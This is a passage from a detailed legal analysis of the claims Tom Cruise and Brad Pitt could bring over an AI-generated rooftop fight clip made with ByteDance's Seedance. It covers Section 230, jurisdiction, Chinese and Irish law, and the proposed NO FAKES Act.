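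The actors would have a stronger case if figures showed that customers mostly used Seedance to imitate real people, but no such figures have emerged. They could instead emphasise the word "function" and argue that Seedance's function is to produce Cruise whenever a user asks for him, but then every generator's primary function would change with each prompt, and the word "primary" would exclude almost nothing. The law is also unclear about a face-swapping app that works with anyone's photograph. The app exists to reproduce identifiable people, but not one particular person, and many of its users may upload pictures of themselves.

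ByteDance's knowledge of the misuse would be easier to prove. After SAG-AFTRA's statement of 13 February, the company could hardly have believed that its users had permission to imitate film stars, but knowing about misuse does not change a tool's primary purpose.

### X and Section 230

A platform's best defence is usually Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", usually a user. If the law applies, X is not liable for Robinson's post, even if it knew about the post and left it up.

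Section 230 protects users as well as websites, so it may cover people who reposted the clip. It could also cover Robinson if No Film School is right that a Chinese company made the video and he only shared it. If he generated it himself, he was the content provider and Section 230 doesn't protect him.

The law makes an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this includes a state's right of publicity.

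In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers only federal law. The court worried that websites could not manage the many different state laws, as Goldman (2021) explained in *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Publicity Rights Claims*. Under this rule, Section 230 would block Cruise from suing X in California for violating his right of publicity. He should still be able to bring a federal trademark claim for false endorsement, but the clip is a weak basis for one.

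The Third Circuit took the opposite view in 2021. Karen Hepp, a television newscaster in Philadelphia, found her photograph in a dating-app advertisement on Facebook, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). She sued under Pennsylvania's right of publicity. A divided court let her case against Facebook continue because, on the most natural reading, a state law can be an intellectual property law. District courts in New Hampshire and New York had already reached similar conclusions, as *Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023) shows.

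*Hepp* follows the statute's wording more closely, since "any law" does not naturally mean "any federal law". But the Ninth Circuit's worry has become more serious since 2007. Illinois now bans some free replicas that California allows, and a national platform cannot easily show a video in one state and hide it in the next. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has settled the matter.

An actor who got past Section 230 would still have to prove that X violated his rights. Hepp's photograph appeared in an advertisement, but Robinson's clip did not advertise anything. The actors' best theory against X would be that it kept distributing a replica after they told it they did not consent, which might violate the Illinois or Tennessee rules. *CCBill* and *Hepp* do not bind federal courts in either state.

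### Is generated video the toolmaker's own content?

ByteDance might also invoke Section 230 by arguing that Robinson provided the information and Seedance merely processed it. This is difficult to argue because the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a video can have more than one provider. None of the rulings discussed here decides whether a company that runs a generator counts as a provider.

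Liability may depend on how Robinson made the clip. If he typed only two lines, he supplied an idea and ByteDance's model supplied the faces, the rooftop, the movements and the sound. It would be odd to say that all of this came from "another" provider. If Peterson is right that someone uploaded photographs and stunt footage, the user contributed much more, and ByteDance could more plausibly compare Seedance to editing software, although the model still generated every frame.

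ByteDance is therefore likely to lose this argument, at least for a clip made from text alone. The argument matters most in places that follow *CCBill*, because where courts follow *Hepp*, Section 230 would not protect ByteDance from a publicity claim anyway. Even if ByteDance loses the argument, the actors would still have to show that it used their likenesses to hold it liable.

### Comparing the three defendants

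| Defendant | Strongest claim | Strongest defence | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | He knowingly published a replica (Illinois or Tennessee law) | Free speech, since the clip was fiction and sold nothing | An order to delete the post, and small damages |
| ByteDance | It sells a service that generates the actors' faces (New York section 51) | The user chose the faces, and the tool has many other uses | An order to block the two likenesses, and possibly substantial damages |
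| X | It kept showing a replica after the actors objected (Illinois or Tennessee law) | Section 230 | Removal of the copies that the actors identify |

A demand that a platform remove videos can fail if the account closes before the court rules. Kenjiro Tsuda, a Japanese voice actor, asked a Tokyo court to make TikTok delete more than 180 videos narrated by an AI clone of his voice. The account had more than 200,000 followers and an anonymous operator. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the court accepted that publicity rights can protect a voice, but dismissed Tsuda's demand because the account had already closed. The Tokyo Ticker adds that the court did not decide whether anyone had violated Tsuda's rights.

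Cruise and Pitt could start by asking X to remove the clip, which costs little and requires no lawsuit. To prevent similar clips, they could pursue ByteDance, the only one of the three that can change how Seedance works. The claim against ByteDance is less certain than the Illinois claim against Robinson, and the actors would first have to find an American court with jurisdiction over the company.

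## Which country's courts and laws apply

Cruise and Pitt are American, Robinson is Irish and ByteDance is Chinese. X is the only American defendant and the one best protected by Section 230. Before a US judge could consider a claim against Robinson or ByteDance, the actors would have to show that the court has personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that defendant. Even then, the court might have to apply the law of another state or country.

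### When a US court has power over a foreigner

Constitutional due process limits a US court's personal jurisdiction, which is its power over a defendant. A court can hear any claim against a company in the state where the company is "at home", normally where it has its legal seat or headquarters. ByteDance's parent company has its legal seat in the Cayman Islands and its main offices in Beijing, so no US state qualifies. A court elsewhere can hear a claim only if the company deliberately directed activity at the place where the court sits and the claim arises from or relates to that activity.

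The case closest to Robinson's is from 1984, when the Supreme Court let the actress Shirley Jones sue a writer and an editor of the *National Enquirer* in California, although both worked in Florida. Their article was about her work in California, relied on sources there and did most of its harm there. Pitt could similarly argue that the video showed two Hollywood stars and alarmed Hollywood. But in 2014 the Court held that the claimant can't be the only link between the defendant and the state. Robinson posted the clip for the whole world, and an actor who no longer lived in California would feel less of the harm there.

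Some judges interpret these rules generously. The software company Cadence sued Chinese firms in California for evading the technical locks on its programs, and the judge relied partly on the effects of their actions. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the holding on jurisdiction as probably correct but sweeping. The firms had also clicked through a licence that named a court for disputes, whereas Robinson had no agreement with either actor.

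Serving Robinson with court papers in California may be an easier way to sue him there. A state's courts generally have power over anyone served while in that state, however short the visit, so he could hardly dispute jurisdiction if a process server found him at a meeting in Los Angeles. His home and his location when he posted the clip have not been established.

The Illinois replica rule gives the actors one of their best claims against Robinson, but it would be hard to use. Robinson is not known to have done anything in Illinois, and people there could see his post only because X is available everywhere. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois has held that a website's availability in a state is not enough for jurisdiction. A California judge could in theory apply Illinois law, but would need a good reason to choose it over California law.

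### What ByteDance's US business changes

ByteDance has done business in the United States for years, mostly through TikTok. That is of limited help to the actors, because Robinson posted the clip on X and their claim has little to do with TikTok. ByteDance also gave up control of TikTok's US operations in January 2026 to a joint venture in which it kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

ByteDance's best argument against American jurisdiction over the original clip is that it launched Seedance 2.0 only in China. *Bit Parts* (Soocher, 2017) describes a similar case against the Chinese video site Youku. Triple Up, which said it owned the internet rights to three Taiwanese films, sued after one of its lawyers was able to stream them in Washington, D.C. The court ruled that Youku's failure to block American viewers from films its users had uploaded did not give the court jurisdiction. If an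 outsider got into Seedance despite ByteDance's restrictions, ByteDance's position is at least as strong as Youku's.

Selling to Americans can give a US court jurisdiction over a foreign company. American Girl, a doll company, sued the foreign web shop Zembrka in New York over counterfeit products. The trial judge dismissed the case because he did not think Zembrka had transacted business in the state. The federal appeals court disagreed because New Yorkers had placed and paid for orders, even though the shop never delivered them, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Second Circuit Clarifies Showing Necessary to Satisfy New York's Long-Arm Statute* (2024). ByteDance now sells access to Seedance through CapCut in the United States, so a New York court would probably have jurisdiction over a claim about a clip that a paying customer made in New York.

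The companies behind MiniMax's Hailuo generator had their headquarters in Shanghai and Singapore, but a California court still found that it had jurisdiction over them in the studios' case. Loeb & Loeb explain that the court considered the companies' contacts with the United States as a whole, and that an application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough. A ByteDance application for the name Seedance might have the same effect.

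However, a court can count contacts with the whole country this way only for a claim under federal law. The studios had a federal claim, copyright infringement. The right of publicity comes from state law, so the actors would need to show contacts with a particular state or add a federal claim, most likely false endorsement. A court that accepted the federal claim could choose to hear the state claims too, but false endorsement is a weak claim over the original clip.

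Suing one of ByteDance's US companies would avoid much of this. ByteDance Inc., the defendant in the scraping suit, is one of them. It moved to dismiss that suit, arguing that the YouTube creators had no standing (ByteDance, 2026). A court in San Francisco can easily hear a case against a company that operates in California. But Cruise would then have to show that this company, not an affiliate in Beijing, built or offered the version of Seedance that generated his face.

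Delivering court papers to a foreign defendant can also delay a case. Specialists told the studios suing MiniMax that formal service in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. Meanwhile, the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the studios filed it. The delay ended when MiniMax's American lawyers offered to accept the papers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026). ByteDance could do the same, but it has no obligation to.

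### Enforcing a US judgment abroad

The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can still enforce an American judgment based on reciprocity, meaning roughly that American courts would do the same for a Chinese one. A court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment on this basis in 2017, and other Chinese courts have since done the same. A Chinese court can refuse if the defendant did not receive proper notice, if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction or if enforcement would harm China's public interest.

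Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court at the end of 2021 lets judges refuse to enforce the part of an American award that clearly exceeds the claimant's actual loss. If Cruise won the same amounts as Tom Waits, a Chinese court might enforce the $375,000 in compensation and refuse the $2 million in punitive damages. The guidance also does not cover intellectual property judgments, and it is unclear whether a Chinese judge would count the right of publicity as intellectual property.

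The plaintiff would not need a Chinese court to collect an award of money if the ByteDance company that lost had enough money or property in the United States to pay it. An order to change how Seedance works would be harder to enforce in China than an award of money, but a US court could pressure ByteDance through its American business.

A judgment against Robinson might be harder to enforce in Ireland than one against ByteDance in China. Irish courts enforce an American money judgment only if the defendant was in the United States when the case began or agreed to the court's jurisdiction, and Ireland's Supreme Court declined to relax this rule in 2012. If Robinson stayed at home and ignored a California lawsuit, the actors could win by default and still collect nothing in Ireland.

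### Chinese law on faces and voices

Chinese law protects a person's likeness mainly as a personality right rather than a commercial asset. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, defines a portrait as an external image by which people can identify a particular person. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026) said that an AI-generated image does not have to be an exact replica, and that viewers' comments can help prove that they recognised the person. The comments under Robinson's post would therefore be useful evidence.

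Article 1019 of the Code forbids making, using or publishing someone's portrait without consent, and also forging it "by means of information technology". An actor suing over the silent fight would therefore have to prove that:

1. people can identify him in the video;
2. the defendant made, used, published or forged his portrait;
3. he did not consent, and no exception applies.

China's earlier civil law prohibited using a citizen's portrait without consent "for the purpose of profit", but the Civil Code dropped those words, so Robinson's giving the clip away would matter only to the amount of damages. The Code has exceptions for uses such as news reporting, teaching and personal study, but it has no general exception for fiction or parody and nothing like California's transformative-use test. Article 1023 extends the same protection to voices, so the talking version would violate a second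 right.

Since January 2023, China has also required companies that offer face or voice editing to tell users that they must inform the person being edited and get that person's separate consent. The rule fits an uploaded photograph of Pitt well, but it is less clear that typing his name counts as "editing" his face. Regulators enforce the rule, so it does not give Pitt a claim of his own, though a violation could help him show that ByteDance was at fault.

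On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued guidance on AI disputes, the *Opinions on the Lawful Trial of Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2026). The court tells judges to support a person whose name or portrait was used without consent to generate and publish a recognisable digital figure. It sets a similar rule for synthetic voices, and it treats making such a figure say false things as defamation if they lower the person's reputation. The invented confession about Epstein might count as defamation if viewers took it seriously. The guidance applies existing law, so it should also be relevant to a video from February.

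Under the guidance, if an AI generator produces content that violates a person's rights, the provider is liable if it does not promptly stop generating that content after the person notifies it. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. If a user maliciously prompted the violation, the user is liable, and the provider is also liable if it ignores a notice. A letter from Pitt's lawyers could have made ByteDance responsible for later videos of him, but probably not for the first one. SAG-AFTRA's public statement is a poor substitute for such a letter because it named no actor.

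The court does not encourage claims about training either. Judges should generally accept the use of personal information that is already public, within reason, unless the person has expressly refused or the use affects them significantly. Cruise could send a refusal, but nobody has reported that he did. Xinhua's *Rule of Law as an Escort for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that people in urgent cases can also ask for an injunction against both the user and the AI company, and gives the example of sexual rumours spread with a face swap.

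### The Beijing ruling on a cloned voice

The leading Chinese precedent is about a voice actor surnamed Yin. She found audiobooks online that used her voice, although she had not recorded them, and traced the voice to an app selling an AI version of it under the name "Moxiaoxuan". *AI-generated voice mimicry infringes on rights* (Cao, 2024) reports that she sued five companies, including the media company that had supplied her recordings.

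On 23 April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for her. According to Akin's *China's First Voice-Cloning Infringement Judgment* (2024), the court held that a synthetic voice is identifiable if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can associate it with her by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. This test is easier to meet than the one in Tom Waits's case, where listeners had to believe they were hearing Waits himself. A viewer could recognise Cruise's voice even while knowing that the imitation was artificial.

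The media company owned the copyright in Yin's recordings, but the court held that this did not include permission to clone her voice. The same distinction would stop a studio from licensing Cruise's voice to ByteDance merely because it owns his films. Two of the companies had to pay Yin a total of 250,000 yuan, or $34,502 by the conversion in SHINE's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*. Other defendants that had used or sold the product without fault did not have to pay damages. Nobody appealed, so the ruling is final (CIPLawyer, *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld*, 2024).

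Yin's case, like Lehrman's in New York, is of limited help to Cruise and Pitt because the companies in both cases built a product out of one particular person's voice. Chinese courts also follow precedent less strictly than American ones, although the 2026 guidance adopts much of the same reasoning.

### Zhao Liying's lawsuit

A case still undecided in November 2026 involves a company in ByteDance's group. Zhao Liying, one of China's best-known actresses, sued the operator of Hongguo, an app for dramas with very short episodes. She also sued the operator's sole owner, Beijing Douyin Information Service, and a man surnamed Shi. Douyin is ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. DoNews' *Hongguo Faces a Major Test over Portrait Rights* put Hongguo's total users at 430 million.

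Zhao alleges that dramas on Hongguo used AI to blend her features into their characters, and that some used her picture on their covers to attract viewers. No public court document confirmed these details, according to Phoenix Tech's *Zhao Liying Has Sued Hongguo Short Drama* (2026). She is seeking removal of the dramas, a public apology, damages and her costs. The Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing heard the case online on 10 November. SET Entertainment News's *Zhao Liying Sues Douyin's Parent Company Too* (2026) reported that there was still no verdict on 19 November.

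That report puts her claim at 810,000 yuan, but the figure is probably from another lawsuit. First Scene's *Zhao Liying Sues over Portrait Rights* (2026) attributes it to her case against a company in Henan province over infringing products.

The main dispute is likely to be about how much the platform should have checked. The lawyer Lin Feiran told Chen (2026), in *Zhao Liying Sues Hongguo Short Drama*, that Hongguo may not be protected by China's safe harbour for services that remove material after notice, because it reviews dramas before releasing them. Lin thought Douyin, as a storage provider, had a better chance. IT Times's *When Will the AI "Face Theft" Storm End?* (2026) also argued that Hongguo can't be both a gatekeeper and a neutral channel, though it acknowledged the cost of comparing every frame with every star's face.

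A week after the hearing, Hongguo announced that it had blocked, removed or repaired 43,992 works with suspected portrait problems by the end of October, 99 percent of them through its own checks, according to Guancha's *Hongguo Short Drama Takes Special Action on Portrait Infringement* (2026). It had also received over 1,500 complaints since April and found a fairly clear violation in about 60 percent of them. Hongguo can use these figures to show that it took the problem seriously, but they also help Zhao show that the company knew about it. Hongguo admitted that blending faces, the technique Zhao complains about, defeats some of its filters.

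A victory for Zhao would not settle whether ByteDance is liable for what Seedance generates, because Hongguo distributes finished dramas and nothing in the reports suggests that Zhao sued over the program that made them. The case is more useful to Cruise or Pitt as a sign of whether a Beijing court will hold a ByteDance company responsible when someone else puts a famous person's face in a video.

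Winning might not bring much money. Ziniu News's *Internet User Who Insulted Zhao Liying Must Apologise and Pay 50,000 Yuan* (2026) reported that Zhao received an apology and 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) in a separate case over insulting doctored pictures that a man had posted in a Douyin group chat. Cruise's lawyers would probably charge more than that to prepare the case.

### Ireland and Denmark

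If Robinson lives in Ireland, Irish courts could hear a case against him without a dispute over jurisdiction. But Irish law gives people no general right to control the use of their image. A celebrity can sue for passing off if people are likely to think he endorsed a product, but that does not fit a free film whose maker named the AI tool in his caption. Data protection law might help, because a video of a recognisable person can count as his personal data, but Irish law has an exemption for artistic expression.

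A defamation claim is more promising in Ireland than in the United States, at least for the talking version. Cruise would not have to prove actual malice, and Robinson would have to prove that a damaging statement was true. But the confession would be just as hard to believe there. Cruise would normally have to sue within one year, though a judge can extend this to two.

In 2025 the Irish politician Malcolm Byrne introduced the Protection of Voice and Image Bill, which would make some unauthorised uses of another person's voice or image a crime. Even if the bill passes, it cannot make Robinson's February post a crime, because the Irish constitution forbids retroactive offences.

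Denmark's government took a different approach in 2025, proposing to amend the Copyright Act so that people would need consent to publish a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance or voice. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, and performers would get an additional right against imitations of their performances. Copyright law is a strange place for such a rule, but the rule would also cover non-commercial uses.

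The Danish proposal appears to cover the rooftop fight, although Robinson could argue that the clip falls under its exceptions for satire, parody or social criticism. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, seven weeks after he posted the clip. Even on that schedule, it would have come too late for the original post, though it might have covered copies published afterwards. A Danish court could also probably address only the harm in Denmark, and neither actor has an obvious connection to the country.

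### The clearest claim on paper

Cruise and Pitt's clearest claim would be under China's Civil Code, because they are recognisable, did not consent, and had their likenesses forged with a computer. They would not have to prove that Robinson sold anything or that the clip lacked new expression. They would also have three years to claim damages, compared with one in New York.

Foreigners can bring such claims in China. In 2020 a Shanghai court ordered Qiaodan Sports, a Chinese company that had used the Chinese version of Michael Jordan's name, to apologise to him and pay 300,000 yuan for his distress.

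But a Chinese court might not apply the Civil Code to the American actors' claims. Under China's 2011 statute on foreign-related cases, judges decide online violations of portrait rights by the law of the place where the victim habitually lives. If Pitt lives in California, the court could apply section 3344, with its commercial requirement. If Cruise was living in England, where he has made many of his recent films, the result could be worse for him because English law has no general image right. Chinese courts often apply Chinese law when both sides argue the case under it, but ByteDance would have good reason to object.

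The other obstacle is finding the right defendant. The Code's rule fits Robinson best, but he is not known to live or own assets in China, and he posted the clip on X, which China blocks. ByteDance is based in China and could pay damages, but under the 2026 guidance it would probably become liable only after ignoring a proper notice, and neither actor is known to have sent one.

A new clip made in the US would give Cruise and Pitt much better options. If a customer in New York used CapCut to make another video of Cruise fighting, the original restriction to China would no longer protect ByteDance from a US court, and Cruise could sue under New York law without having to enforce a judgment in Beijing. He would still have to persuade the judge that ByteDance, and not just its customer, had used his likeness.

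## The NO FAKES Act: a proposed federal right over digital replicas

Most of the American laws that might help Cruise and Pitt are state laws, and California's and New York's cover living people only when someone uses their likeness for advertising or trade. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a federal right over digital replicas that applies even when nobody makes any money. Senators introduced the current version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June after changing several details. It has not become law. Some news stories still link to the 2025 version, S. 1367.

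### What counts as a digital replica

The committee text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as an individual's voice or visual likeness. The definition applies only if the individual did not perform in the work, or did perform but someone materially altered the performance's "fundamental character."

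The rooftop clip fits this definition because neither actor performed in it, and it would still fit if two stuntmen did, as Peterson believed. It would also fit without dialogue, since the definition covers a visual likeness on its own. Giving Cruise new dialogue in a scene from one of his old films would probably count as materially altering a real performance.

The words "computer-generated" and "highly realistic" exclude many of the imitations in older cases. The backing singer who imitated Bette Midler was human, and Samsung's robot was not realistic enough to be mistaken for Vanna White. A comedian playing Cruise in a sketch or a cartoon of him would also fall outside the bill. State law would still apply to all of these.

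### Who owns the right and what they can sign away

Every human being would have the right, including people who are not famous and have never sold the use of their image. The bill calls it a property right, but nobody could sell it outright during his lifetime. The committee added that creditors could not take it through bankruptcy or a court order. These limits partly answer a concern of the law professor Jennifer Rothman, who studies how intellectual property law can "turn people into a form of property", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*

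A living person could still license the right, even exclusively, for up to 10 years at a time. The licence would have to be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The version introduced in May let a representative sign for the person, but the committee removed this option for living adults. Pitt's agent could therefore negotiate a licence, but Pitt would have to sign it himself. For anyone under 18, a licence would need a court's approval, could last no more than five years, and would end when the person turned 18.

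This protection has two large gaps. The limits on licences do not apply if a union contract that addresses digital replicas governs the licence. A company could also keep using a replica it made before its licence expired, as long as it followed the licence's terms. For example, a studio could generate a film in the ninth year of a licence and show it for decades.

A person's heirs would hold the right for 10 years after his death. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed authorised public use of his voice or likeness in the previous two years. The committee added that a film on sale counts as such use if the person is readily identifiable in it, which makes renewal easy for film stars' heirs. Cruise's heirs could probably renew the right for the full 70 years if *Top Gun* stayed on sale.

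### The claim against Robinson

Suppose the bill had been law in February 2026. To win a case against Robinson, Pitt would have to prove that:

1. the clip contained a digital replica of him;
2. Robinson made it available to the public, in a way that affected interstate or foreign commerce or used the means of such commerce;
3. Pitt had not authorised it;
4. Robinson knew this or deliberately avoided finding out.

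Posting a video on X should satisfy the bill's reference to commerce even if the video is free, because Congress uses such phrases to show that it has the power to legislate. Pitt would not have to show that Robinson sold or advertised anything, which would remove the main weakness of his California claim. Robinson would also have trouble denying that he knew the facts, since he credited an AI tool in his caption and had no reason to think that either actor had agreed.

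Donaldson (2026) summarises the bill as covering people who produce an unauthorised replica as well as those who distribute one. The bill's text is narrower, since making a replica does not create liability unless someone makes it available to the public. Robinson could have generated the fight and kept it on his computer without violating the bill. He would still be liable for posting the clip even if No Film School is right that a Chinese company made it.

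Many people on X also shared the clip. Anyone who shared it believing the actors had agreed would lack the knowledge required for liability, and could stay protected by deleting the post as soon as they learned the truth. Robinson could hardly use this rule, because he knew from the start that the actors had not agreed.

His caption would not be a defence. The bill expressly rules out the argument that the defendant disclosed the use of AI or said that the replica was unauthorised. That leaves the exceptions, which cover:

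- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant;
- portrayals of a person as himself in a documentary, historical or biographical manner, even if partly fictional, unless they give the false impression that he took part in an authentic recording;
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody;
- fleeting or negligible uses;
- relevant advertisements for any of these.

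A television report about the clip would clearly qualify, but Robinson's post is a harder case. Cruise and Pitt appear as themselves, and readers of his caption would not think the fight was authentic. However, the clip is hard to call biographical because the fight never happened. The bill allows "some degree of fictionalization", and everything in the clip except the two faces is fiction. The equivalent exception in Illinois does not require the portrayal to be historical or biographical, so Robinson would have a better chance there.

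He could also call the clip a comment on AI and Hollywood, and it did start an argument about both. But if a remark about a tool's abilities were enough to qualify as commentary, anyone could publish any replica with a similar caption, and the rule against relying on disclosure would achieve very little. A court would probably want to see the commentary in the video itself. The talking version is easier to defend as satire because of its absurd exchange about Epstein and Russia, though its target is less obvious.

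Under the bill's wording, Pitt would probably win a claim over the silent fight. Robinson could still argue that the First Amendment protects the clip, since Congress cannot take away a constitutional defence by leaving it out of the bill.

A federal claim might also make it somewhat easier to sue Robinson in an American court, because the court could then consider his contacts with the whole country and not just with California. But a judgment would be no easier to enforce in Ireland.

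### What X would have to do after a notice

The bill would count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so X could not use that statute to block the claim. X would instead get a new safe harbour if it registered an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. It would then become liable only after receiving a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoiding one.

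Pitt's notice would have to identify him, give the clip's location and state his good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised and that none of the exceptions for speech applied. His lawyer or union could send it with his authorisation. SAG-AFTRA's public statement would not have been enough, because it did not identify a particular post.

X would then have to remove the clip as soon as was "technologically and practically feasible". The bill sets no deadline in hours. A notice sent on 12 February, when the clip had just over a million views, might have prevented many of the later views on X, but it would not have affected news reports.

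X would also have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier that a program calculates from a file. The bill requires a fingerprint to make false matches practically impossible, so a cropped copy might escape removal, and the version with dialogue would almost certainly need its own notice. The bill imposes no other duty to search for replicas, so Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) overstates the requirement in reporting that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses.

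If Robinson wanted his post back, he could send a counter-notice explaining, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake. He would have to sign it on paper in front of a notary and give his address and telephone number. Unless Pitt sued first, X could restore the post after at least 14 days, but it would not have to.

Robinson would also have to consent to the jurisdiction of an American court. The version introduced in May would have let Pitt sue a foreign user wherever in the United States the platform "may be found", a test X would easily have met. The committee changed this to wherever the user may be found. If Robinson stayed in Ireland, he could argue that he could not be found anywhere in the United States. The change may be a drafting correction, but it weakens one of the bill's few provisions for suing foreign users.

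The bill would make anonymous users easier to identify. Pitt could ask a court clerk for a subpoena, an order requiring X to hand over information about an account's owner. This might have helped the Japanese actor Kenjiro Tsuda, whose case involved an anonymous TikTok account, but it would not help Pitt against Robinson, who posted under his own name.

### Why ByteDance would probably not be liable

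A toolmaker would be liable for its product in any of three situations:

- the company designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals";
- the product has only limited commercial use apart from producing such replicas;
- the company promotes it as a product designed to produce them, or knowingly works with someone else who does.

Seedance has many uses besides copying particular people, so it probably falls outside both the bill's rules on design and commercial use and Tennessee's law.

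The rule on promotion is the most promising for the actors because it applies even to a general-purpose tool. If an official ByteDance account invited customers to make their own Tom Cruise fight videos, the company could be liable. Robinson's caption is not enough unless ByteDance was working with him, and there is no evidence that it was.

If none of these three rules covers a product, the bill protects its maker from liability for the replicas that users publish. This includes secondary liability, which is responsibility for helping someone else break the law. ByteDance could therefore know that thousands of users were publishing unauthorised videos of Cruise and still not be liable under the bill just for supplying Seedance. It would lose this protection if it published a replica itself, for example by putting the rooftop fight on its launch page.

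This is a surprisingly good result for ByteDance, given that the studios and SAG-AFTRA blamed the company far more than they blamed Robinson. The protection has a sensible purpose, since a toolmaker liable for every possible face might have to block many lawful videos, including satire. But the bill would give the actors little help against the only defendant that can change how Seedance works.

### A worked example of damages

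A successful claimant would recover either a sum fixed by the bill or actual damages plus the defendant's additional profits, whichever is greater. The fixed sum depends on who the defendant is and, for platforms, on whether they made a good-faith effort to set up the required removal system. A platform that made no such effort would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work, the figure in most headlines about the bill.

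The table shows what Pitt would recover from each defendant if he sent X a valid notice about the silent fight but could not prove any actual loss. The amounts exclude any punitive damages and legal fees.

| Defendant's conduct | Calculation | Pitt recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson posts the clip | 1 work × $5,000 | $5,000 |
| X removes the clip promptly and meets the safe harbour's other conditions | No liability | $0 |
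| X has made a good-faith effort to comply but wrongly leaves this clip up | 1 work × $25,000 | $25,000 |
| X has made no such effort and shows the clip 100 more times | 100 × $5,000 | $500,000 |
| X has made no such effort and shows the clip 1,000 more times | 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million, reduced to the maximum | $750,000 |

X would reach the $750,000 maximum after 150 displays, which a popular post can get in seconds. The talking version would be a separate work with its own award. Cruise should be able to recover the same amounts as Pitt, because the bill makes the defendant liable to "the injured party". X might argue, though, that the two men have to share a single limit.

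If Pitt could prove that the clip cost him a $2 million fee, he would recover the $2 million instead of the fixed sum. Proving the loss would be as hard as it is under California law.

Robinson's $5,000 is still almost seven times California's minimum of $750. The rule on legal fees may matter more. Robinson would have to pay Pitt's reasonable fees if he lost, but Pitt would have to pay Robinson's only if Pitt had not sued in good faith. Under California law, the losing side pays whether or not it acted in good faith.

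### Which state laws would survive

The bill would displace state-law claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as films, songs and probably Robinson's clip. But it exempts claims that existed on 2 January 2025, laws specifically about sexual or election-related replicas, and older state laws about tools that can produce replicas. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under Revised NO FAKES Act* therefore goes too far in predicting that the bill would largely replace the existing patchwork of laws. The sponsors' description in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, is more accurate because it refers to future state laws.

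The Illinois replica rule would survive by one day, since it took effect on 1 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 would also survive, including its rule about tools. Washington's 2026 amendment, Montana's new law and the protection New York added for deceased performers in December 2025 came too late, so they would apply to replicas in advertisements but generally not to those in films.

The exception is a little less clear for California's section 3344. It covers older claims "regarding a digital replica", and section 3344 does not mention replicas. The most natural reading is that a claim about a replica qualifies even if the law behind it is more general. Cruise and Pitt could then add a federal claim to their state ones, and New York's section 51 would remain available against ByteDance because the bill protects toolmakers only from claims under the bill itself.

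### From a discussion draft to a blocked vote

The Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in July 2024. It said the law should protect everyone, apply to both commercial and noncommercial uses, and cover distributing a replica but not merely making one. It also recommended letting people license the right but not sell it, and giving platforms a safe harbour if they remove replicas after notice. S. 4591 follows nearly all of this advice.

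The NO FAKES Act departs from the U.S. Copyright Office's advice in two ways. The bill gives courts a fixed list of free speech exceptions, while the Office preferred to let them weigh free speech case by case. The Office also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, but the bill would prevent most new state protections against digital replicas in expressive works.

The bill is slightly older than the Office's report. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts S. 4591 as the fourth version, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) reports that six witnesses told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the bill should balance artists' control over their likeness with free speech. The 2026 version added the counter-notice procedure and an exemption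 for libraries, archives and research institutions.

Many companies that rarely agree about AI support the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the MPA, Disney and OpenAI endorsed it after its introduction in the Senate, IPWatchdog reported. TikTok praised the 2026 version as a "clear, federal standard", and YouTube also supports it, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The technology companies' support is less surprising because the bill would demand little of companies that make general-purpose tools.

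On 18 June the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote, although Roll Call reported that Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech. The committee also adopted an amendment protecting people who publish a replica that resembles someone purely by coincidence. It applies only if the person it resembles is not publicly recognised or his likeness has no commercial value, so it would not protect anyone who published a replica of Cruise.

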